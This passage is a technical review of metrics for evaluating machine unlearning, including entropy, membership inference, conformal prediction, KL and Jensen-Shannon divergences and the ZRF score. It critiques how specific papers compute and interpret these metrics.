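Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of classes, when all classes are equally likely. In the running example, the retrained model's entropies are 0.43, 0.94, 1.33 and 1.31. Model B's are all 1.39, the maximum for four classes. Entropy also measures how far an output is from uniform, but Golatkar and colleagues used it to compare groups of examples.

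*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar et al., 2020) plots the distribution of each model's output entropy on the retain, forget and test sets, where lower entropy means higher confidence. The original model was very confident on both the retain set and the forget set. The retrained model was less confident on the forget set because it had not been trained on those images. The paper's two unlearning methods, which add noise to the weights, brought the forget-set distribution closer to the retrained model's.

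The plot also shows why the "Streisand effect" described earlier can be worse than not unlearning at all. Under the original model, the forgotten images look like any other training images. After training on random labels, their entropies cluster tightly around the value for guessing, so an observer could pick out the images that someone had asked to delete. Forget accuracy did little to reveal this problem when the forget set was a whole class, because random relabelling came fairly close to the target error of 100%.

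A close match between entropy histograms is weaker evidence than a poor match, because a histogram doesn't show which example has which entropy. Model A and the retrained model have identical histograms even though they assign the same four entropies to different examples.

### A membership test built on loss

Membership inference reduces such comparisons to a single number. The simplest version chooses a cut-off and classifies every example with a lower loss as part of the forget set and every other example as unseen. Grimes, Abidi and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature in *Gone but Not Forgotten* and found that the most common test in unlearning research is a logistic regression that predicts from an example's loss whether it belongs to the forget set.

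Kurmanji and colleagues describe their version in detail. They collect the unlearned model's losses on equal numbers of forgotten and test examples, and clip them to between −400 and 400 to remove anomalies. They fit the logistic regression on four fifths of these losses and measure its accuracy on the rest, then rotate the split and average the five results:

attack accuracy = ½ × (share of forgotten examples classified as forgotten + share of unseen examples classified as unseen)

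The usual target is 50%, the accuracy of guessing. A retrained model was trained on neither group, so its losses on the two should be indistinguishable if the examples are of the same kind. Tsiolakis and colleagues also aim for 0.5, but their printed formula omits a factor of ½, so guessing would score 1.

The table gives some of the results of Kurmanji and colleagues for removing 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class from two kinds of network, averaged over three seeds:

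| Model or method | Attack accuracy, ResNet | Attack accuracy, All-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| **Retrained model** | **54.00%** | **48.73%** |
| Original model | 65.33% | 71.40% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 64.00% | 74.97% |
| SCRUB | 78.00% | 54.30% |
| SCRUB with rewinding | 58.67% | 54.30% |

On the ResNet, SCRUB made the forgotten images easier for the attack to identify than they were before unlearning, because it raised the model's error on them too far. Reverting to an earlier checkpoint lowered attack accuracy to 58.67%. Attack accuracy on the retrained ResNet was 54%, so 54% is a better reference than 50%.

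With a small forget set, the test is too noisy to be useful. When Kurmanji and colleagues removed ten images from CIFAR-100, attack accuracy was 58% for the original model and 45% for the retrained one, but the retrained model's results had a standard deviation of 19 points over ten runs.

The test also needs unseen examples of the same kind as the forgotten ones. Otherwise an attack on a forget set of cats could succeed by distinguishing cats from other animals, without detecting membership. *UNO* (2025) found a similar problem with image generators called variational autoencoders. The models' loss on the class to be forgotten differed significantly from their loss on the retained class even before unlearning, so a low loss did not reliably indicate membership.

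Logistic regression on the loss alone can also miss differences between forgotten and unseen examples. If the two groups have the same mean loss, the best-fitting regression has a slope of zero and gives every example a 50% chance of being forgotten. This happens even if the forgotten examples all have exactly the same loss, as they do under model B, as long as that loss equals the test set's mean. A histogram of the losses would show the difference.

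### What an average success rate hides

Suppose that an attack always recognises 10 of 200 forgotten examples, and guesses at random on the other 190 and on 200 unseen examples. On average, it will classify 10 + 95 + 100 = 205 of the 400 correctly, an accuracy of 51.25%. Ten people's data are fully exposed, even though this accuracy is close to the 50% expected from perfect unlearning. Grimes and colleagues argue that evaluations should report worst-case figures because users care mainly about the worst outcome for themselves.

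The result also depends on the strength of the attack. In experiments by Hayes and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a simple attack that used one rule for all examples was right less than 55% of the time against the two best unlearning methods. A stronger attack, which compares many models to set a separate rule for each example, beat guessing by two to three times as much. Every unlearning method they tried left some examples easier to identify than before. The simple attack ranked the methods in a similar order to the stronger one, so it may be useful for comparing methods even though it overstates the privacy they give.

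Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, report what share of forgotten examples an attack identifies when it wrongly flags at most 1% of unseen ones. Guessing would identify 1%. Against an unlearning method based on gradient ascent, their attack identified at least 20% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and up to 54% when the forget set consisted of selected seven-word sequences from Wikipedia text. They also argue that random forget sets understate the risk, because most randomly chosen examples are not very vulnerable.

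### When the true label remains plausible

A model can get a forgotten example wrong and still rank the correct class a close second. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification*, look for such cases with *conformal prediction*, a way of turning a model's output into a set of plausible labels. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Set aside some unseen examples for calibration, 2,000 in their first experiment.
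2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the model's probability for its correct class.
3. Find the threshold that 95% of these scores fall below.
4. For a new example, include every label whose score, 1 minus its probability, is below the threshold.

The set should contain the correct label for about 95% of unseen examples. When a model gets a forgotten example wrong but the correct label is still in the set, Shi and colleagues call it "fake forgetting". They counted these cases after removing a random 10% or 50% of CIFAR-10:

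| Method | Wrong answers, 10% removed | Correct label still in set | Wrong answers, 50% removed | Correct label still in set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retrained model** | 431 | 132 (30.6%) | 2,745 | 1,573 (57.3%) |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 192 | 112 (58.3%) | 647 | 431 (66.6%) |
| Training on random labels | 380 | 173 (45.5%) | 2,625 | 1,795 (68.4%) |

When a model answers wrongly, the correct label often remains a candidate, but calling this "fake forgetting" is misleading. It also happens in 30.6% and 57.3% of the errors made by the retrained model, which never saw the examples. Shi and colleagues say they don't attribute fake forgetting to the retrained model and claim only that a wrong answer is poor evidence of forgetting. The percentages also depend on how many errors a model makes. With 10% of the data removed, fine-tuning has a higher percentage than retraining but fewer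 cases (112 against 132), because it makes less than half as many errors, which is its more obvious failure.

Two other numbers avoid this difficulty because they cover the whole forget set. *Coverage* is the share of examples whose correct label is in the set, and *set size* is the average number of labels in it. Shi and colleagues divide coverage by set size to get a score they call the conformal ratio. These are their results on the forget set with 10% removed:

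| Dataset and method | Coverage | Set size | Conformal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, retrained model** | **0.941** | **1.089** | **0.864** |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | 0.994 | 1.008 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 0.970 | 1.242 | 0.788 |
| CIFAR-10, SalUn | 0.987 | 1.132 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-10, NegGrad+ | 0.934 | 1.068 | 0.875 |
| **Tiny-ImageNet, retrained model** | **0.944** | **1.876** | **0.503** |
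| Tiny-ImageNet, fine-tuning | 0.994 | 2.133 | 0.466 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, random labels | 0.969 | 17.890 | 0.054 |

A random forget set should behave like unseen data, so its coverage should be about 0.95, and the retrained models come close. Fine-tuning gives 0.994 on both datasets, which suggests that the model still retains information about the examples.

Set size, the number of labels that are plausible for an image according to the model, reveals over-forgetting. After training on random labels, the Tiny-ImageNet model's sets contain nearly 18 labels for a forgotten image, compared with 8.6 for a test image. The retrained model's sets contain fewer than two for either. The forgotten images stand out because the unlearned model is more uncertain about them, much as they did in the entropy plots of Golatkar and colleagues.

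The conformal ratio can hide errors in coverage and set size. On CIFAR-10, SalUn's coverage and set size are both too high, but the two errors cancel in the division, so its ratio is only 0.008 from the retrained model's, the smallest difference of any method in the paper. NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, is closer to the retrained model on both coverage and set size but ranks second on the ratio.

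Shi and colleagues also suggest treating a lower ratio as better for applications such as removing biased labels. Random relabelling scores better than retraining by that rule on both datasets. For privacy, they recommend using the gap to the retrained model.

### How to report loss

A mean forget loss is hard to interpret without the individual losses. A histogram shows whether a few extreme values dominate the mean and whether the forgotten examples form a separate cluster. The same plot should include the unlearned model's losses on test examples from the same classes. If the forget-set losses are lower than the test losses, the model probably still retains information about the forgotten examples. A long tail of higher losses suggests over-forgetting.

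A second histogram should show a retrained model's losses on the forget set. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes a similar comparison on CIFAR-100, plotting the probability of the true label before and after unlearning for both retraining and an inexact method.

The choice of scale affects which differences are visible in a histogram. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 nearly overlap, as do the corresponding losses of 0.01 and 0.0001. For their membership test, Hayes and colleagues convert each probability to ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives 4.6 and 9.2 for these two. This scale separates degrees of memorisation at high probabilities and degrees of over-forgetting at low ones. Papers should also report whether extreme losses were clipped, since clipping changes the mean.

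A histogram can't distinguish model A from the retrained model, because model A has the same losses in a different order. A scatter plot with one point per example can, with the retrained model's loss on one axis and the unlearned model's on the other. If the two models matched perfectly, every point would lie on the diagonal, but model A's loss falls as the retrained model's loss rises. If a paper reports only one number, the mean absolute difference per example is more informative than the difference in means, which is zero for model A. Like label disagreement, the mean absolute difference needs a baseline from several retrained models.

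## Distance from a uniform or untrained output

Both the scatter plot and the per-example difference need a retrained model. Another kind of metric compares the unlearned model's outputs on the forget set with a reference that requires no training, usually the *uniform output*, which gives every class the same probability. The idea is that a model with no information about an example would not give any class a higher probability than the others.

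### KL divergence from uniform

With K classes, the uniform output u gives each class a probability of 1/K. The metric is the mean of KL(p‖u) over the forget set, where p is the model's output for one example. Putting 1/K into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(p‖u) = Σ p(i) ln(p(i) ÷ (1/K)) = Σ p(i) ln p(i) + ln K = ln K − entropy of p

The middle step works because the probabilities add up to one. The metric therefore decreases as entropy increases. Its minimum is zero, when all classes are equally likely, and its maximum is ln K, when one class has all the probability. *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses this divergence as a training objective and points out that the two bounds make optimisation stable.

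Swapping the two distributions gives a different quantity:

KL(u‖p) = −ln K − (1/K) Σ ln p(i)

KL(U ‖ p), where U is the uniform distribution and p is the model's output, gives every class the same weight, however small its predicted probability. Since ln p(i) falls without limit as p(i) approaches zero, a single class with a tiny probability can make the result very large. In KL(p ‖ U), such a class contributes almost nothing, because its logarithm is multiplied by p(i).

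| Mean over the forget set | Original model | Retrained model | Unlearned model A | Unlearned model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖u) | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
| KL(u‖p) | 2.89 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |

Model B has a perfect score in both directions, although it differs from the retrained model on every example. Model A again ties with the retrained model.

Neither formula uses the correct label, so a model that gave 0.99 to a wrong class on every example would score 1.32, the same as the original model. A model that gave 0.28 to the correct class and 0.24 to each of the others would still label every example correctly, yet it would score 0.002, which is almost perfect.

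The direction of the KL divergence matters most when the forget set is a whole class. Suppose a model retrained without one of the four classes gives that class a probability of one in a billion and divides the rest equally among the other three. KL(p‖u) is 0.29, but KL(u‖p) is 4.62, much worse than the original model's 2.89. KL(u‖p) penalises the retrained model for giving almost no probability to a label that was not in its training data.

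### The metric's origin in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. *Federated Unlearning* (Romandini, Mora and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways of removing one participant's contribution. It lists KL divergence from uniform among the metrics for checking the removal, and credits it to *VeriFi* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022). *VeriFi* aims to let departing participants check for themselves that the shared model has forgotten their data. They can't retrain the model, but they can run it on their own examples. The paper calls the uniform distribution "an ideal case of unlearning".

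Gao and colleagues give the formula as KL(p‖u), where p is the model's output and u is the uniform distribution, but their results don't fit it. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so KL(p‖u) cannot exceed ln 10, about 2.30, yet they report values from 6.75 to 8.47. Their results on three other datasets also include values above the corresponding limits. They probably computed KL(u‖p), which is an easy mistake to make in PyTorch, the software they used, because its KL function takes the model's output first and the reference second but computes KL(reference‖output). Romandini and colleagues print the same formula and give its range as zero to infinity, which is correct only for KL(u‖p).

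Gao and colleagues first tested whether unlearning was needed. They compared a model whose participant had left with one whose participant stayed to the end of training. On CIFAR-10, the final divergences on that participant's data were 8.47 and 8.31, so they concluded that the model still remembered the data after the participant left. But with 100 participants holding similar pictures, training on the other 99 participants' data could also make the model confident about those examples. The comparison doesn't include a model trained without the participant from the start, so it can't separate the two explanations.

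Romandini and colleagues include the retrained model in a simulation with 500 participants, one of whom left halfway through 100 rounds of training. When all participants had similar data, the outputs on the departed participant's examples stayed further from uniform than the retrained model's until the end. When the data differed between participants, the gap disappeared within a few rounds. The survey's table of metrics lists lower divergence as better, but interpreting this experiment requires comparing the divergence with the retrained model's.

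KL divergence from uniform did poorly as a general check in Gao and colleagues' own tests. They measured it, along with accuracy, loss and an estimate of the data's influence, on all of the departing participant's examples before and after applying seven unlearning methods. None of the four metrics reliably showed a change for all seven methods, though any of them could fairly easily detect full retraining or noise added to the participant's updates. The paper recommends checking a few specially chosen examples instead.

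### The Zero Retrain Forgetting score

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, use an untrained network as the reference instead of an exactly uniform output. Its weights are random, so its predictions contain nothing learned from any data. Their Zero Retrain Forgetting (ZRF) score is

ZRF = 1 − (1/n) Σ JS(M(x), T(x))

The sum runs over the n examples in the forget set. M(x) is the output of the model under test, T(x) is the output of the untrained network, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them. A score of 1 means the two outputs are identical on every example. The paper gives the lowest possible score as 0, which requires base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms, the score can't fall below about 0.31.

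An untrained network usually gives all classes similar probabilities, so the running example can use a uniform output in its place. With base-2 logarithms, the original model scores 0.49, the retrained model and model A both score 0.86, and model B scores 1. The models rank in the same order as they do by KL divergence from uniform.

Computing the score doesn't require retraining, because the comparison is with a network with random weights, which takes no training. Chundawat and colleagues say that neither 0 nor 1 is desirable. In their example, a model that has to forget Boeing aircraft but has seen other aeroplanes should still classify most Boeings as aeroplanes. The best score is therefore the retrained model's, and where no retrained model exists, they suggest using the score on a test set instead.

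This substitute works for a random forget set, but not for one made up of a single kind of image, such as rockets. Restricting the test set to unseen rockets wouldn't solve the problem, because a model that gives random outputs on all rockets would still pass.

The main experiment merges the 100 classes of the image dataset CIFAR-100 into 20 broader ones, such as people and vehicles, and removes one of the original classes. These are the results for a ResNet-18 network:

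| Removed images | Forget accuracy, retrained | Forget accuracy, unlearned | ZRF, original | ZRF, retrained | ZRF, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets | 3% | 2% | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Mushrooms | 4% | 1% | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Lamps | 14% | 5% | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Babies | 82% | 77% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Sea | 83% | 84% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

A model retrained without images of babies still classifies 82% of those images as people, because it has trained on boys, girls, men and women. Its ZRF score is 0.87, which is much closer to the original model's 0.84 than to the unlearned model's 0.98. Across ten experiments, five of which use a second network, a vision transformer, the original model's score is closer to the retrained model's in five, the unlearned model's is closer in four, and one is a tie. Chundawat and colleagues present the rise from 0.87 to 0.99 on rockets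 as a sign of effective forgetting, although the retrained model scores only 0.93.

The ZRF score can detect differences that accuracy misses. On the sea images, the unlearned model's accuracy is within one point of the retrained model's, but its ZRF score is far higher. It still tends to pick the right class, but with much less confidence than the retrained model.

The absolute values are hard to reconcile with the formula. If an original model gave nearly all the probability to one of the 20 classes, its score against a uniform reference would be about 0.41 with natural logarithms or 0.15 with base 2. The original models score between 0.84 and 0.93, even though they classify 77% to 98% of these images correctly. The calculation probably included some scaling that the formula leaves out. Comparisons between models in the table would still be valid, but the scores can't safely be compared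 with those from another implementation.

### Exclusive Unlearning's entropy threshold

A language model assigns a probability to each of the V tokens (words or parts of words) in its vocabulary, so a uniform output gives each token a probability of 1/V. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) train models towards this output on everything except one subject they want to keep, such as medicine. Because the model itself generates the text to be forgotten, there is no fixed forget set, and so no retrained model to compare with.

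To decide whether the model has forgotten how to respond to a prompt x, they let it generate 256 tokens, pick 32 positions at random and compute

Δ(x) = |mean of KL(p‖u) over the 32 positions − ln V|

where p is the model's output at one position. Since KL(p‖u) equals ln V minus the entropy, the two ln V terms cancel and the formula reduces to

Δ(x) = mean entropy over the 32 positions

Sasaki and colleagues set the threshold at 5.0 and describe the test as a check on whether the output is close enough to uniform, but they don't state which side of the threshold counts as forgotten. Δ is zero when a model is certain of every token and ln V when its output is uniform, so it shouldn't be read as a distance from uniform. For the paper's Llama 3.2 models, which have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, ln V is 11.8. "Forgotten" must therefore mean a Δ above 5.0. The opposite rule would reject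 fluent medical answers, which the method is meant to keep.

A model choosing evenly among about 148 tokens would have an entropy of 5.0. That is a tiny part of the vocabulary, and the KL divergence from uniform is still 6.8, more than half the maximum. The threshold therefore detects incoherent text, which can be far from uniform. The paper's examples of passing outputs are strings of unrelated words and fragments. Several contain medical terms such as "hypertension", "cholesterol" and "arterial", so even the incoherent text seems skewed towards the subject the model was trained to keep.

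When an output passes, the system replaces it with a fixed refusal, so the metric is part of the defence as well as a measurement. Sasaki and colleagues tested the defence with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. On the smallest Llama model, the jailbreaks produced harmful answers about half the time before unlearning and at most 0.3% of the time afterwards.

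They also tried thresholds of 1.0 and 3.0, and the jailbreak success rate stayed at or below 0.4%. This is weak support for choosing 5.0, because a lower threshold makes the system refuse more often and so could hardly have let more attacks through. The risk of a low threshold is that it rejects good medical answers, and the comparison doesn't report how many it rejected.

High entropy also doesn't mean the knowledge is gone. After the researchers fine-tuned an unlearned model on just 400 examples of ordinary instructions, the attack success rate rose to about 40%. They concluded that the method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them.

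### Training and grading on the same quantity

Many unlearning methods train the model to give uniform or random outputs on the forget set. For these methods, measuring how far the model's outputs are from uniform or random mostly tests whether the training achieved its objective.

Chundawat and colleagues' method trains a copy of the original model, called the student, with two teachers. On retained examples, the student learns to match the original model. On forget-set examples, it learns to match an untrained network by minimising the KL divergence between their outputs. The ZRF score also compares the student with an untrained network on the forget-set examples. In all ten experiments, the method scores higher than retraining, so a ranking by ZRF would put it ahead of the reference it is supposed to imitate.

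The paper's other measurements are more informative because the method doesn't directly optimize them. After the vision transformer was made to forget images of babies, a membership inference attack gave those images an average membership probability of 0.14, compared with 0.91 on a model retrained without them. This gap suggests that the method made the model too uncertain about the images (the "Streisand effect"), although Chundawat and colleagues treat a lower probability as better.

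Tran and Le (2025), in *WSS-CL*, also train the model towards uniform outputs on the forget set, but they evaluate it by comparing its accuracy and membership inference attack results with those of a retrained model. A method that produces perfectly uniform outputs can fail this evaluation, because its accuracy on a random forget set would be no better than guessing, and so lower than the retrained model's.

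Grading on the training objective is less of a problem in *Exclusive Unlearning*, because the model trains on text it generated and is tested on harmful prompts it has not trained on. High entropy on those prompts is evidence that the training generalised, but not that it erased anything.

A model's outputs can also suggest more forgetting than tests of what remains inside it. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applied Chundawat and colleagues' method to each of ten classes in turn. Accuracy on the removed class fell to 0% for eight of them and to 16% and 18% for the other two. An existing relearning attack, which tries to restore a removed class, then raised accuracy to between 70% and 98%. The paper's own attack was less consistent, with accuracy ranging from 0% to 80%. Measuring how much of this recovery came from leftover knowledge would require running the same attacks on a model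 retrained without the class, since that model might also learn the class quickly.

*RULER* (2026) found that a simplified version of the method passed its output-based tests at all three sizes of forget set. The paper also measured how far the model's internal representations of the forgotten records were from those of the retain set. With 1% of the data removed, the method pushed them further away than any of four other unlearning methods did. A larger distance is not necessarily better, because records that a retrained model would place among similar retained ones shouldn't end up far from them.

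### When a uniform output is the right target

The metric is practical because it needs only the model and the forget-set examples, without their labels. Anyone who can see the model's full output can compute it, including a person whose data a company claims to have removed.

Distance from a uniform output also suits some requests that retraining would not satisfy. Suppose a model predicts from a photograph whether someone has a particular illness. Removing one person's photograph and retraining might not change the prediction about them, because the model can learn the same signs from other patients. If that person objects to the confident prediction itself, a uniform output meets their request even if retraining would not. The metric measures this directly, but it should also cover slightly altered copies of the photograph. If the output is uniform only for the exact file, someone could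 easily recover the prediction by making a small edit.

Uniform outputs are also safer than deliberately wrong ones. Jiang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying the Right to Be Forgotten*, argue that unlearning should make a model uncertain about the forgotten examples instead of making it misclassify them. Unlike gradient ascent, training towards a uniform output has a definite end point. An uncertain answer may also be less harmful to the person concerned than a confident false statement.

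A uniform or untrained output is usually the wrong target for ordinary data deletion. If someone asks for a photograph of their cat to be removed, a model retrained without it has still been trained on thousands of other cats and will probably recognise this one as a cat. A uniform output would therefore be over-forgetting, which Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues note is detectable.

A uniform output also differs from what retraining produces when a whole class is removed, because it gives the removed label the same probability as any other. In Chundawat and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, models made to forget one or two classes still labelled 4% to 10% of the removed images correctly, while the retrained models labelled none correctly. The researchers say this random guessing better protects private information from exposure, but it also means the model still predicts a label that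 a retrained model never would.

When the forget set is a random sample, the metric is still useful without retraining if its target is the divergence on test images rather than zero. A value above that target suggests that the model retains information about some images in the forget set, and a value below it suggests over-forgetting.

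## Output differences from a retrained or original model

A retrained model provides a separate target for each forgotten example, such as high confidence on the ordinary picture in the running example and low confidence on the unusual one, whereas a uniform output provides the same target for all of them. Paired measures compare two models' outputs on each example and average the differences, so they can detect the fault in model A, which produces the right set of values but on the wrong examples.

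Like the accuracy gap, output differences from a retrained model can't be measured without retraining, so they mainly serve to test methods on small models. In discussing distances between weights, *Unrolling SGD* (2021) notes that anyone who has a retrained model could use it and skip approximate unlearning, and the same applies when comparing outputs.

### The formulas and what dominates them

Let r be the retrained model's list of probabilities for an example, u the unlearned model's list, and n the number of examples.

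label disagreement = (number of examples on which the two models choose different labels) ÷ n

The share of differing labels ranges from 0 to 1. *SUPREME* (Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues, 2026), a software framework for testing unlearning methods, instead uses the share of matching labels and calls it "completeness". Two different wrong labels count as a disagreement, whereas a comparison of right and wrong answers would treat them as the same. Examples near the boundary between two classes dominate the measure because a tiny change in probability can flip their labels.

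activation distance = √( (1/n) Σ ‖r − u‖² )

The "activations" are the final outputs after softmax, and ‖r − u‖ is the Euclidean distance between the two models' lists of outputs, the square root of the summed squared differences. The distance ranges from 0 to √2 (about 1.41), and it reaches √2 when each model puts all its probability on one class and the two classes differ. Large absolute differences dominate the distance, so a fall in one class's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 barely changes it.

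The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023) describes activation distance as a comparison with a retrained model, but implementations differ. Andreou and colleagues trace one version, which uses absolute differences and ranges from 0 to 2, to Golatkar and colleagues, and another, which uses Euclidean distance, to Chundawat and colleagues. Khan and colleagues use the same name for a distance between hidden activations in the second-to-last layer of a language model, rather than between outputs.

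KL(r‖u) = Σ r(i) ln(r(i)/u(i))

KL(u‖r) is KL(r‖u) with the two models swapped. Papers average either version over the examples, and neither has an upper limit. KL(r‖u) is large when the unlearned model gives almost no probability to a class that has a non-negligible probability under the retrained model, and KL(u‖r) is large in the reverse case. *Symmetric KL* adds the two directions. Some papers halve the sum, so values from different papers can differ by a factor of two for this reason alone.

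Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed ln 2 (or 1 with base-2 logarithms), and small probabilities affect it much less than they affect KL divergence. If the original model in the running example had a confidence of 0.9999 instead of 0.99, its KL divergence from the retrained model would rise from 1.71 to 3.89, but its Jensen-Shannon divergence would only rise from 0.22 to 0.24.

### The running example

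On example 1, the retrained model assigns a probability of 0.90 to the correct class and 0.033 to each of the other three. Model A assigns 0.10 to the correct class and 0.30 to each of the others.

KL(r‖u) = 0.90 ln(0.90/0.10) + 3 × 0.033 ln(0.033/0.30) = 1.98 − 0.22 = 1.76

The total can't be negative, even though single terms can be. Model A's values on the other three examples are 0.18, 0.19 and 1.76, which bring its overall mean to 0.97.

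| Difference from the retrained model | Original model | Unlearned model A | Unlearned model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 25 points | 0 points | 50 points |
| Label disagreement | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Activation distance | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| KL(retrained‖model) | 1.71 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| KL(model‖retrained) | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Symmetric KL (sum) | 2.57 | 1.95 | 0.82 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

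The accuracy gap puts A first and B last. KL from the retrained model reverses their order, and the original model comes last.

With four classes, a model that gives each class a probability of 0.25 has a KL divergence from the retrained model of at most ln 4, or about 1.39, on any example, because it never assigns a class a probability near zero. The uniform output's KL is a useful benchmark and takes no extra training to compute. An unlearned model with a higher KL matches the retrained model's predictions less well than a model that ignores its input.

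The direction of KL also changes whether A or the original model ranks closer to the retrained model. A is much closer under KL(r‖u), which puts the retrained model first. A is slightly further away under KL(u‖r), so unlearning appears to have made things worse. The difference comes mainly from example 4, where the original model gives the three wrong classes a total probability of 0.01 and the retrained model gives them 0.90. KL(r‖u) is more sensitive to this kind of leftover overconfidence. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses KL(r‖u), while Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues use KL(u‖r).

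### The distance between retrained models

Retrained models differ from seed to seed, so even a perfectly unlearned model will differ somewhat from any one of them. Suppose a second retrained model assigned probabilities of 0.80, 0.85, 0.30 and 0.20 to the correct class on the four examples. The KL from the first retrained model to the second would be 0.04, and Model B's 0.38 would be about nine times the difference between seeds. If retrained models were typically 0.35 apart, 0.38 would be close to what perfect unlearning would give.

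The baseline is the distance between pairs of several retrained models that differ only in their random seed. The distances from each unlearned model to each retrained model should be similar. A distance below the baseline doesn't mean the method is better than retraining. A model whose outputs equalled the average of many retrained models would have an activation distance of only about 71% of the baseline, because its outputs would contain no seed variation.

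Four papers from 2026 use paired measures without reporting this baseline. Andreou and colleagues came closest, with ten retrained models for each removed class, one per seed. That is enough for 45 pairs, but they only report distances between unlearned and retrained models. Their accuracy figures suggest that retrained models can vary widely. When they removed a random 0.1% of a set of celebrity photographs, about 18 pictures, retrained ResNet-18 networks labelled 88.3% of the removed pictures correctly, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points. Each seed also drew a different forget set, so this spread isn't due to training alone.

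The other three papers are by Khan and colleagues, who use one retrained model per setting; Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues; and Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026). The last, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, proposes RELOAD, a method that works from stored gradients after the forgotten data has been deleted. When RELOAD was used to remove a random tenth of the data from a ResNet-18, the unlearned model's symmetric KL divergence from the retrained model on the forget set was 0.19 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 0.53 on CIFAR-10 and 1.23 on CIFAR-100.

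The KL of 1.23 on CIFAR-100 may mean that RELOAD worked less well there, or it may partly reflect variation between training seeds. The retrained model gets only 75% of the CIFAR-100 forget set right, compared with 94–95% on the other two datasets, and models that are often wrong probably differ more from seed to seed. Comparing the 1.23 with the KL between two retrained models would show how much of it is due to unlearning.

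The same problem affects the results of Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues. Their eleven variants have KL values between 0.380 and 0.482, although the accuracy gaps range from 0.56 to 3.86 points. Much of the KL may be common to all the variants. Seed variation and the retrained model's shorter training could both contribute to this shared part.

### Distance from the original model

Measuring the distance from the original model needs no retraining, but it doesn't show whether the outputs have changed in the right way. Romandini and colleagues list a form of activation distance that compares predictions on the forgotten data before and after unlearning, with higher values as better. In the running example, the KL from the original model is 0.87 to both the retrained model and A, and 1.32 to B. If higher were better, B would score above the retrained model. A matches the retrained model's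 distance exactly, even though its outputs are wrong on every example.

Zhang and colleagues examine this distance, which they call "Forget KL", in an appendix. Their method, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), lowers the probability of forgotten answers, as gradient ascent does, but makes smaller updates for an answer once its probability has fallen well below the original model's. For logistic regression, they prove that gradient ascent changes the model's raw scores on the forget set in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO changes them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

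One experiment compared several methods on a small artificial classification task with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to retain. Before unlearning, the original model's KL divergence from the retrained model was 1.70 on the forget set and 0.02 on the retain set. Within 1,200 steps, all but one method reached a KL divergence below 0.005 on the forget set. The exception, which trained on random labels for the forget set and ordinary labels for the retain set, stayed too close to the original model.

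Gradient ascent had the opposite problem, as it kept moving the model away from the original after 1,200 steps, and the distance from the retrained model on the retain set grew rapidly. The best compromises between forgetting and retention had a moderate Forget KL. In a larger test, which involved removing facts about invented authors from a language model, Forget KL rose sharply under gradient ascent but levelled off under NPO, which also came closer to the retrained model.

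Zhang and colleagues conclude that maximising Forget KL, as some earlier work did, may be a poor objective. Their results support this but don't establish a target value, because the methods also differ in other ways and a moderate value for one model could be extreme for another. The natural target is the retrained model's distance from the original, but measuring it requires retraining.

The original model is more useful as a second baseline. If it is closer to the retrained model than the unlearned model is, doing nothing would have given a better score. Khan and colleagues checked this for the 170 unlearned models that kept a retain accuracy of at least 70%. Only 65 were closer to the retrained model than the original was by Jensen-Shannon divergence on the forget set, although most were closer in forget and retain accuracy. The result depended heavily on the dataset, with 49 of 85 models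 closer on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, but only 16 of 85 on MMBench, a general test of image understanding.

Khan and colleagues trained the original and retrained models with the same seed, which may have made their outputs more alike than those of two independently trained models. If so, leaving the original model unchanged was an unusually strong baseline. A second retrained model with a different seed would show whether the shared seed had this effect.

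### What the paired measures add to accuracy

The clearest case is the removal of a whole class, where many methods reach the target accuracy of 0%. Andreou and colleagues made a vision transformer forget five celebrities, one at a time, and tested it on unseen photographs of the removed person. The retrained model always got these wrong. The figures are means over the five people and ten seeds:

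| Method | Accuracy gap (points) | Activation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Training on random labels | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Loss-free version of the same method | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Training with an untrained teacher | 17.90 | 0.48 |
| UNSIR | 35.52 | 0.61 |

Selective Synaptic Dampening shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set, and UNSIR damages the model's knowledge of a class and then repairs the rest. Three methods have an accuracy gap of zero, but by activation distance, training on random labels leaves the outputs almost twice as far from the retrained model's as Selective Synaptic Dampening does. The two measures can differ because activation distance depends on the probability the model gives each wrong label, while accuracy counts all wrong labels the same.

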